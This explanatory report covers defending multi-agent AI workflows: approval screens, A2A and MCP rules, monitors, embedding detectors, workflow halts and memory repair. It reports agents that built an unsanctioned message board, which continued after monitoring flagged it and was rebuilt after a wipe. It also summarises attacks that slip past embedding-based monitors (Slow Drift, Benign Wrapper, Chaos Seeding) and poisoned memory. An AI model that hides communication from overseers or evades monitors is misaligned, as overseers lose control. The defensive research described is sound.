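| Payee and price limits (Louck and colleagues) | They stopped all 634 redirected payments and all 534 inflated ones | They passed all 597 purchases with an unrequested extra item |
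| Second source for news (Wang and Saxena) | A false headline lowered the simulated price by 0.1% instead of 9.6% | It did not prevent selling in response to falling prices |
| Automatic freeze outside the model (Wang and Saxena) | The same headline lowered the price by 1.1% | It was triggered 0.6 to 2.4 times an hour, depending on the model, when nothing was wrong |

These figures exclude the staff time and delay that a second source would add in a real company. A phone call before each address change may take five minutes, or a day if the depot is closed. The wholesaler can measure this delay by running the new rule unenforced for a few weeks and counting the requests it would have held.

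### Human approval

People can stop an irreversible action when automatic checks leave doubt. A2A lets an agent pause a task that needs approval by moving it to a state meaning "authorisation required" and describing the proposed action. If the agent's client is also an agent, that client can pause its own task and pass the request up until it reaches a person.

Ghumare stresses that pausing a task does not authorise anything, and that a credential given during one pause does not automatically cover later messages in the task. The credential should go directly to the agent that asked for it, because if it passes through a chain of agents, each of them can read it.

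Critics object that people approve such requests without reading them, which is plausible given the workload alone. If the wholesaler makes 400 transfers a day and each takes two minutes to review, the reviewer needs more than 13 hours a day. If the system asks only about transfers above 200 cartons and deliveries to a changed address, and this leaves 12 requests a day, the reviewer needs 24 minutes.

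Reviewers who receive fewer requests have time to read each one carefully, but they may not do so. If one request in 1,000 is false, someone who reviews 12 a day will see a false one about every 83 days, and may stop looking for them. The company can test reviewers' attention by occasionally adding a false request that the software will never carry out. If reviewers approve four out of ten of these, the company should expect human approval to stop about 60% of similar attacks.

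Reviewers may approve an action too quickly if they see only "Replenish northern depot, all checks passed". A better screen shows the old and new values, the original sentence from the email, every unverified claim and the part of the action that nobody can undo. Ordinary software should build this screen from the original records, because an agent's summary may repeat the falsehood that the reviewer is supposed to catch. AP2 bars language models from its approval screen.

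For the riskiest changes, the system can require the reviewer to enter information that is not on the screen, such as a stock count that the northern depot's manager reads out over the phone. This is slower than pressing a button, but it makes the reviewer consult another source. Unanswered requests should expire without effect, and each agent should be limited in how many it can send, so that an attacker cannot wear reviewers down. Cyber defence may need a different default, since doing nothing can leave an intruder connected.

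These remedies are based mostly on expert judgment. The trading experiments had no human reviewers, and the payment experiments by Louck and colleagues had no real customers. Still, their rule for more expensive purchases interrupted no legitimate purchase where the customer had set a budget, which suggests that limits stated in advance can spare people many approval requests.

### What A2A and MCP require

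A2A has firm rules about connections and logins, but leaves most decisions about authority to the builder.

| Protection | Status in A2A 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Encrypted connections | Required in production |
| Authentication of the client | Required for every request |
| Check of the server's certificate | Recommended |
| Permission check | Required for every operation, under rules that the builder writes |
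| Signed agent card | Optional, though clients should verify a signature before trusting a card |
| Refusal of expired or revoked signing keys | Required when a client verifies a card |
| Regular replacement and revocation of credentials | Recommended |
| Limits on the rate of requests | Recommended |
| Signed messages, value caps and second sources | Left to the builder |

The permission check also covers requests to see a task. Someone who learns the number T-7705 should not be able to read the transfer without permission. Ghumare advises giving the same answer whether the task doesn't exist or the caller isn't allowed to see it, because different answers would let an outsider learn which task numbers are real.

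MCP builds on existing login standards. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), authorisation in the current version is closer to how companies already use OAuth and OpenID Connect. *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (Raj, 2026), a developer's guide written before the final release, lists OAuth 2.1 and tokens tied to a particular server among the requirements. It also describes a June addition that lets a company's login service centrally manage access to approved servers.

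These rules help only where builders apply them. The November 2025 version of MCP made authorisation optional, and it recommended but did not require that a person be able to refuse tool calls. The wholesaler should therefore test whether its MCP servers reject requests with no token and requests with a token meant for another server.

The current version also lets a client store a server's list of tools for a period the server sets. A tool the company has withdrawn may stay on the client's list until that period ends, so the server itself must refuse any call to it.

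### Standards for agent identity

By late 2026, the general standards bodies had published mostly early guidance on agent identity. In February, a centre at NIST, the American standards institute, issued a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. The paper proposed a project and asked for comments, but set no requirements for companies to meet.

OWASP, a non-profit group known for its lists of software vulnerabilities, published a list of the top ten risks for agent applications in December 2025. The list has separate entries for identity and privilege abuse and for insecure communication between agents. Builders can use it to look for missing protections, but it does not specify a message format.

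A2A uses a signature format for agent cards published by the IETF, which develops internet standards. A newer draft on the IETF site, which is an individual's proposal and not an adopted standard, describes cards that show different details to different clients. A carrier could prove to a hospital supplier that it handles refrigerated drugs without showing every visitor its other services and addresses. A2A already has a simpler option, in which an agent publishes a basic card and shows a fuller one only to clients that have logged in.

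## Detecting a compromise, stopping the workflow and repairing records

Signatures and caps will not stop every false message. If the wholesaler's agents have accepted a false address for the northern depot, somebody has to notice, stop the shipments and find everything the address has affected.

### What a monitor can see

A monitor can read messages one at a time before delivery, with little computation. But it cannot tell from the words "the northern depot has moved" whether they are true, and it may miss an instruction that an attacker has split into harmless-looking parts. In some research systems, agents exchange a model's internal numerical states instead of text. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that disrupted such a system by altering those states, which a monitor that reads text would not detect.

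A monitor can also follow the graph of who influenced whom. This could show that four agents agree only because they all relied on one email, but only if those links are logged. Yang and colleagues note that a monitor beside one agent may have a detailed history of its neighbours, while a central monitor covers more of the system, often through coarser logs. A central monitor also gathers sensitive information from every agent, so an intruder who controls it can learn a great deal.

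Comparing agents' claims with outside records can catch a false statement however well the attacker worded it. If the depot record gives one address and last week's signed delivery receipt gives another, someone should investigate. The comparison fails if both records came from the same forged email, and it often comes late. It also won't reveal an eavesdropper, because eavesdropping leaves the records unchanged.

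### Detectors that score messages

Several published detectors combine message content with the graph. They convert each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to those of messages with similar meanings. G-Safeguard and GUARDIAN then use a neural network to score each agent, taking the surrounding messages into account, and cut off the suspicious ones. GUARDIAN also tracks how the conversation changes from round to round.

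In *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026) argue that earlier tests made detection too easy. In those tests, the attackers wrote forceful, persuasive messages while the honest agents kept to the task, so the two groups' embeddings were far apart. A detector trained on such examples can learn a loose boundary between them.

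Suppose the detector gives every honest message a score of at least γ and accepts anything that scores zero or more. If the score can change by at most L per unit of distance between embeddings, the detector must accept every message that lies within this distance of an honest one:

safe distance for the attacker = γ / L

If γ were 6 and L were 20, for example, any message within 0.3 of an honest one would get through. The formula does not show whether such a message can do harm, so the researchers built three attacks to find out. In each, the attacker controls one or more agents and wants the group to choose a particular wrong answer.

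In Slow Drift, the attacker starts by agreeing with the honest agents and moves towards the wrong answer a little each round. Benign Wrapper puts a short malicious instruction at the end of a long, sensible passage. Chaos Seeding provokes disagreement among the honest agents, so that their messages differ more from one another and the attacker's no longer stand out. The table shows the percentage of general-knowledge questions that a group of agents running on Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly.

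| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | GUARDIAN | Confidence scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0 | 68.0 | 67.0 | 68.0 |
| Obvious attack | 21.4 | 42.4 | 34.2 | 62.4 |
| Slow Drift | 36.6 | 43.4 | 32.6 | 62.8 |
| Benign Wrapper | 39.6 | 30.2 | 30.2 | 48.6 |
| Chaos Seeding | 40.2 | 44.2 | 35.0 | 46.8 |

G-Safeguard doubled the group's accuracy under the obvious attack but added only a few points under Slow Drift and Chaos Seeding. Under Benign Wrapper, both detectors did worse than no defence, possibly because they cut off honest agents. On average, the wrapped messages were slightly closer to honest messages than honest messages supporting different answers were to each other.

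On school mathematics problems, however, G-Safeguard improved accuracy under the three new attacks with all three models tested, in one case from 80.6% to 89.3%. The models were also small. The results are a reason to distrust detectors tested only against conspicuous attackers, but they do not show that embeddings are useless for detection.

### Using the model's confidence

The last column of the table shows Zhang and colleagues' alternative. A language model writes by assigning probabilities to possible next pieces of text, and it is uncertain when the probabilities are spread over many options. The researchers averaged the uncertainty at a message's least certain points, then either blocked low-confidence messages or labelled them so that recipients would give them less weight.

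Confidence scores require access to the model's probabilities, which a vendor's agent would not normally reveal over A2A. An honest agent that repeats a forged address also has no particular reason to be uncertain about it. All three attacks were aimed at embeddings, so the experiment does not show how well confidence scores would work against an attacker who tried to defeat them.

Both signals faded as agents repeated one another's claims, so a detector is most useful before a claim has circulated. Without blocking, the ability of confidence scores to separate attackers from honest agents fell from 0.83 in the first round to 0.55 in the third (guessing would score roughly 0.5). With blocking, it was still 0.75 in the third round. By the final round, attacks had succeeded in 48% of cases when every agent could message every other, compared with 16% in the sparsest network.

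### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company's agents send 100,000 messages a day, of which 10 are malicious. A detector catches 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones.

True alerts = 10 × 0.9 = 9

False alerts = 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

Share of alerts that are true = 9 / 1,009 ≈ 0.9%

Automatically blocking every flagged message would stop about 1,000 honest orders, findings and approvals a day to catch nine of the ten malicious ones. If staff spent five minutes checking each alert instead, that would take 84 hours of work a day. For half the alerts to be true, the detector would have to wrongly flag only about one honest message in 11,000.

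Cutting off whole agents would be worse. An agent that sends 1,000 honest messages a day would trigger about ten false alerts, so a rule that cut off an agent after one alert would soon cut off every busy agent.

Automatic blocking is more practical when it covers only actions that are hard to undo. Suppose 2,000 of the daily messages trigger such actions, and all ten malicious messages are among them. Checking only these 2,000 would produce nine true alerts and about 20 false ones, which staff could review in under two and a half hours. The software could hold each flagged message until staff have reviewed it. Alerts about other messages would still be worth storing because they may help an investigator find where a false claim entered the workflow.

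### Stopping the workflow

Suppose a hospital calls the wholesaler to ask where its supplies are, and staff discover the false depot address. They should respond in this order:

1. **Halt irreversible actions.** Staff hold every truck bound for the northern depot and call the drivers already on the road. Shipments to other depots continue.
2. **Isolate the sender.** Other agents stop accepting messages from the intake agent. Staff copy its logs and memory before changing anything.
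3. **Revoke credentials.** Staff cancel the intake agent's keys and any permissions it has passed on.
4. **Find every record derived from the false message.** Staff trace the address forward from the email, including records at other companies.
5. **Correct or reverse.** They restore the true address wherever the false one appears, and arrange for misdirected goods to come back.
6. **Restart from a clean state.** Agents resume work only after staff have checked the records they will read.

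Halting the workflow comes first because trucks would otherwise keep leaving while staff looked for the cause. If the danger is stolen data, staff should cut off outside traffic at once. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends starting by revoking credentials, blocking outgoing traffic, turning off automatic forwarding and making shared storage read-only. These steps help even when nobody knows where the attacker's code is hidden.

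Isolating the sender is seldom enough. In *Airlock*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) planted faults in workflows and compared ways of stopping them. The table shows how often each method prevented all further harmful actions after an alert, and how much healthy unfinished work it typically kept without redoing it.

| Response | Runs with no further harm | Healthy work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
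| A2A: cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A: cancel everything | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph: return to an earlier checkpoint | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock: pause everything affected | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock: block only the dangerous actions | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Cancelling the faulty agent failed when other agents had already read its output. Airlock records what each agent reads, so it can trace a false output to the agents that used it and stop them. Cancelling queued actions would not have been enough either. Across the workflow tests, 76 harmful actions were still preventable when the alert came, but the agents had issued only one of them by then.

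The researchers supplied the alert themselves in these comparisons, so the results do not show whether a detector would have noticed the fault. Airlock also requires every message and action to pass through its own software, and assumes that the attacker neither controls that software nor adapts to evade it. When the researchers overloaded the system by spreading a workflow over as many as 63 sites, records reached the central controller up to 91 seconds late, and only one of 22 runs avoided further harm.

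Stopping the spread did not remove the false information. In a smart-home test, the alert came 15 seconds after an assistant began using a false schedule. Airlock blocked all further wrong lamp commands, but the assistant gave no correct answers about the schedule because the false version was already in its memory.

A shutdown can fail for a similar reason. Zhan and colleagues report that in the July incident at OpenAI, monitoring had flagged the agents' unsanctioned message board, but its significance was not apparent and the run continued. OpenAI later halted the experiments and wiped the repository the agents had used, but newly started agents built another board within two days.

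### Why deleting the first message is not enough

By the time staff delete the forged email, its address may be in the depot record, the planning agent's summary, the dispatch agent's memory and the carrier's address book. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) also lists conversation logs, search indexes and lessons an agent has drawn from past work as places where false information can remain. A false claim can return from any of these after an apparent clean-up. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that it can also pass from one agent's private memory into shared memory and mislead an agent that never saw the original. A test of recovery should therefore count the copies and derived records that agents can still retrieve.

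Deleting too much causes different damage. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) planted false memories in single agents and then asked the agents to repair them. In one example, a supplier's document gives payment details that are valid only until 30 June. The agent stores the account but not the date, so in July it pays the obsolete account.

The study covered 310 cases and 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. On average, agents removed or neutralised the false memory in 86.3% of the cases where it had taken hold, but they did so while keeping all the required valid memories in only 56.1%. A company that checked only whether the false memory was gone would therefore have missed many incomplete repairs. The rate of complete repair also depended heavily on the agent software. With GPT-5.5 and the same memory system, it was 93.3% in one agent program and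 24.0% in another.

Repair is easier when records show where each entry came from. *memorywire* (2026) tested seven recovery procedures, and the best, removing entries from untrusted sources, scored 0.64 on its recovery measure. Searching for suspicious content scored only 0.036, close to the score for doing nothing, because the false entries read like ordinary facts. No automatic procedure could remove a false instruction from an otherwise true and trusted entry without destroying the true part, so a person has to review those entries.

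### Correcting the source and redoing the work

In *PropGuard*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a system that repairs a workflow instead of only cutting off agents. It first scores agents' replies to find suspicious ones. A small language model then follows the links from those replies through messages, memories and tool results. Another model decides which steps are harmful and where the harm began. PropGuard corrects that source, for instance by cleaning a memory or running a tool again, and the later agents redo their work in order.

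The table shows the percentage of tasks the defence protected in a network with random links, and what happened when the researchers cut off the suspicious parts instead of making repairs.

| Attack | No defence | Cut off | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 55.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| False tool output | 51.7 | 86.7 | 96.7 |
| Poisoned memory | 53.3 | 85.0 | 93.3 |

Repair helped because later agents often needed information that cutting off communication would have removed. PropGuard also did better than seven other defences in most settings. However, the tasks were simulated, and the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, an old model. The tests measured whether the system recovered on the task, but not how many false records remained. PropGuard chooses where to look by scoring embeddings of the replies, so the attacks by Zhang and colleagues might hide the source of the compromise from it.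 Yan and colleagues did not test those attacks.

Repeating an agent's reasoning is usually harmless, but repeating its actions can have real effects, such as sending a second truck. In tests by Zhan and colleagues, returning LangGraph to a checkpoint repeated 25 actions outside the system. Message numbers can be used to detect exact copies, but *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a restored agent may write a slightly different request, which the recipient treats as new. Before restarting the dispatch agent, staff should therefore ask the carrier which requests it has already carried out.

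The backup used for recovery has to be older than the false message. If the false address entered at 10:00, the last backup was at 09:30 and staff discovered the problem at 16:00, restoring the backup would also erase all valid changes made since 09:30. Staff would have to re-enter these from the original messages, since the agents' summaries may contain the error. Restored agents must not synchronise with agents that are still contaminated, and at least one backup should be inaccessible to ordinary agents.

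Yang and colleagues identify recovery as a key challenge in their survey. They found that researchers evaluate it less directly than prevention and containment.

### What people can reverse

The four domains differ in how much staff can undo and in what they can do while the agents are offline.

| Action | What people can reverse | Manual fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain order | They can cancel it before shipment; afterwards they may be able to return the goods at a cost | Buyers phone known suppliers and order from a physical stock count |
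| Trade or payment | An opposite trade closes the position at a new price; a bank may recover a transfer if the money is still there | Traders call the broker; staff confirm urgent payments through a known number |
| Medical treatment | They can cancel an order before treatment, but cannot undo a dose or make a late one timely | Clinicians read the original test results, write orders by hand and call the pharmacy |
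| Disconnected machine | They can reconnect it, but cannot recover the lost hours | Analysts read the original logs; the hospital uses a spare system or paper forms |

Cryptocurrency transfers are usually irreversible, so *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) recommends immediate revocation and keys that soon expire.

A manual fallback needs trustworthy information from a separate source and enough staff. Buyers who phone suppliers but read quantities from the contaminated stock record will repeat the agents' mistake. If the agents arrange 400 transfers a day and staff can handle 60, the company has to decide in advance which 60 to handle first. In a hospital, urgent treatment should continue under a clinician's direction while the agents are stopped.

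### A test before deployment

A company can measure how well it would recover by planting a harmless false value in a copy of the workflow. For example, the wholesaler could change the northern depot's address to that of its own head office. Simulated carriers and banks should receive all outgoing messages, so that the test doesn't send out real trucks or move real money.

The team runs the copy several times with the false address and several times without it, then compares the records. The people on duty should not know when the false value will appear. These results are invented:

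| Measure | How to calculate it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | Records and simulated actions that the false address changed | 14 records, 3 shipments |
| Detection time | False entry to first correct alert | 40 minutes |
| Stopping time | Alert to last affected action | 10 minutes |
| Repair | False records corrected ÷ all false records | 11 of 14, or 79% |
| Preservation | Valid records still correct ÷ valid records before the repair | 198 of 200, or 99% |

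The percentage understates the risk if one of the three uncorrected records is the planning agent's memory, because the agent could write the false address back into the depot record. The team should therefore restart the workflow, run another simulated day of orders and check whether the address returns. It should also count duplicate shipments.

Zhan and colleagues varied when the alert arrived, which is worth copying. The team can run one case where the alert arrives before any other agent has read the false address, and another where it arrives afterwards. If staff contain the early case but not the late one, faster detection would help. If they contain neither, the problem is in the response.

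The company should set its recovery targets before the test. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) argues that organisations should specify recovery, including how long it may take, when they deploy a system. *Always-On Agents* (2026) proposes borrowing two measures from database engineering: the time allowed for recovery and the amount of recent data the company can accept losing. The paper found that researchers often describe ways to roll an agent back but almost never measure how well those methods work. The wholesaler might allow four hours for recovery and the loss of up to 30 minutes of valid updates. If it makes a backup only once a day, it will miss the data-loss target unless it can recover later updates from another source.
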